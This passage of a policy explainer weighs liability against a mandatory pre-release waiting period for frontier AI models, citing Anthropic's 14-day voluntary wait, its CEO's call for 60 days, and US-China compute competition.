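Liability would give companies a reason to test more and respond faster, while letting them choose how. But courts can act only on harm that somebody notices and traces to a model, so they would miss hidden interval cases. Liability also works poorly if the damage is greater than the company could pay.

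Anthropic has so far voluntarily chosen a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for the industry. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply, and Anthropic's example gives his argument some support, because the company chose the shorter wait even though he campaigns for a longer one.

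A law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, which worries people on both sides of the dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage would survive a 60-day wait if export controls hold. The wait would do less to contain a dangerous capability that a Chinese open-weight model already has, since anyone could use that model in the meantime.
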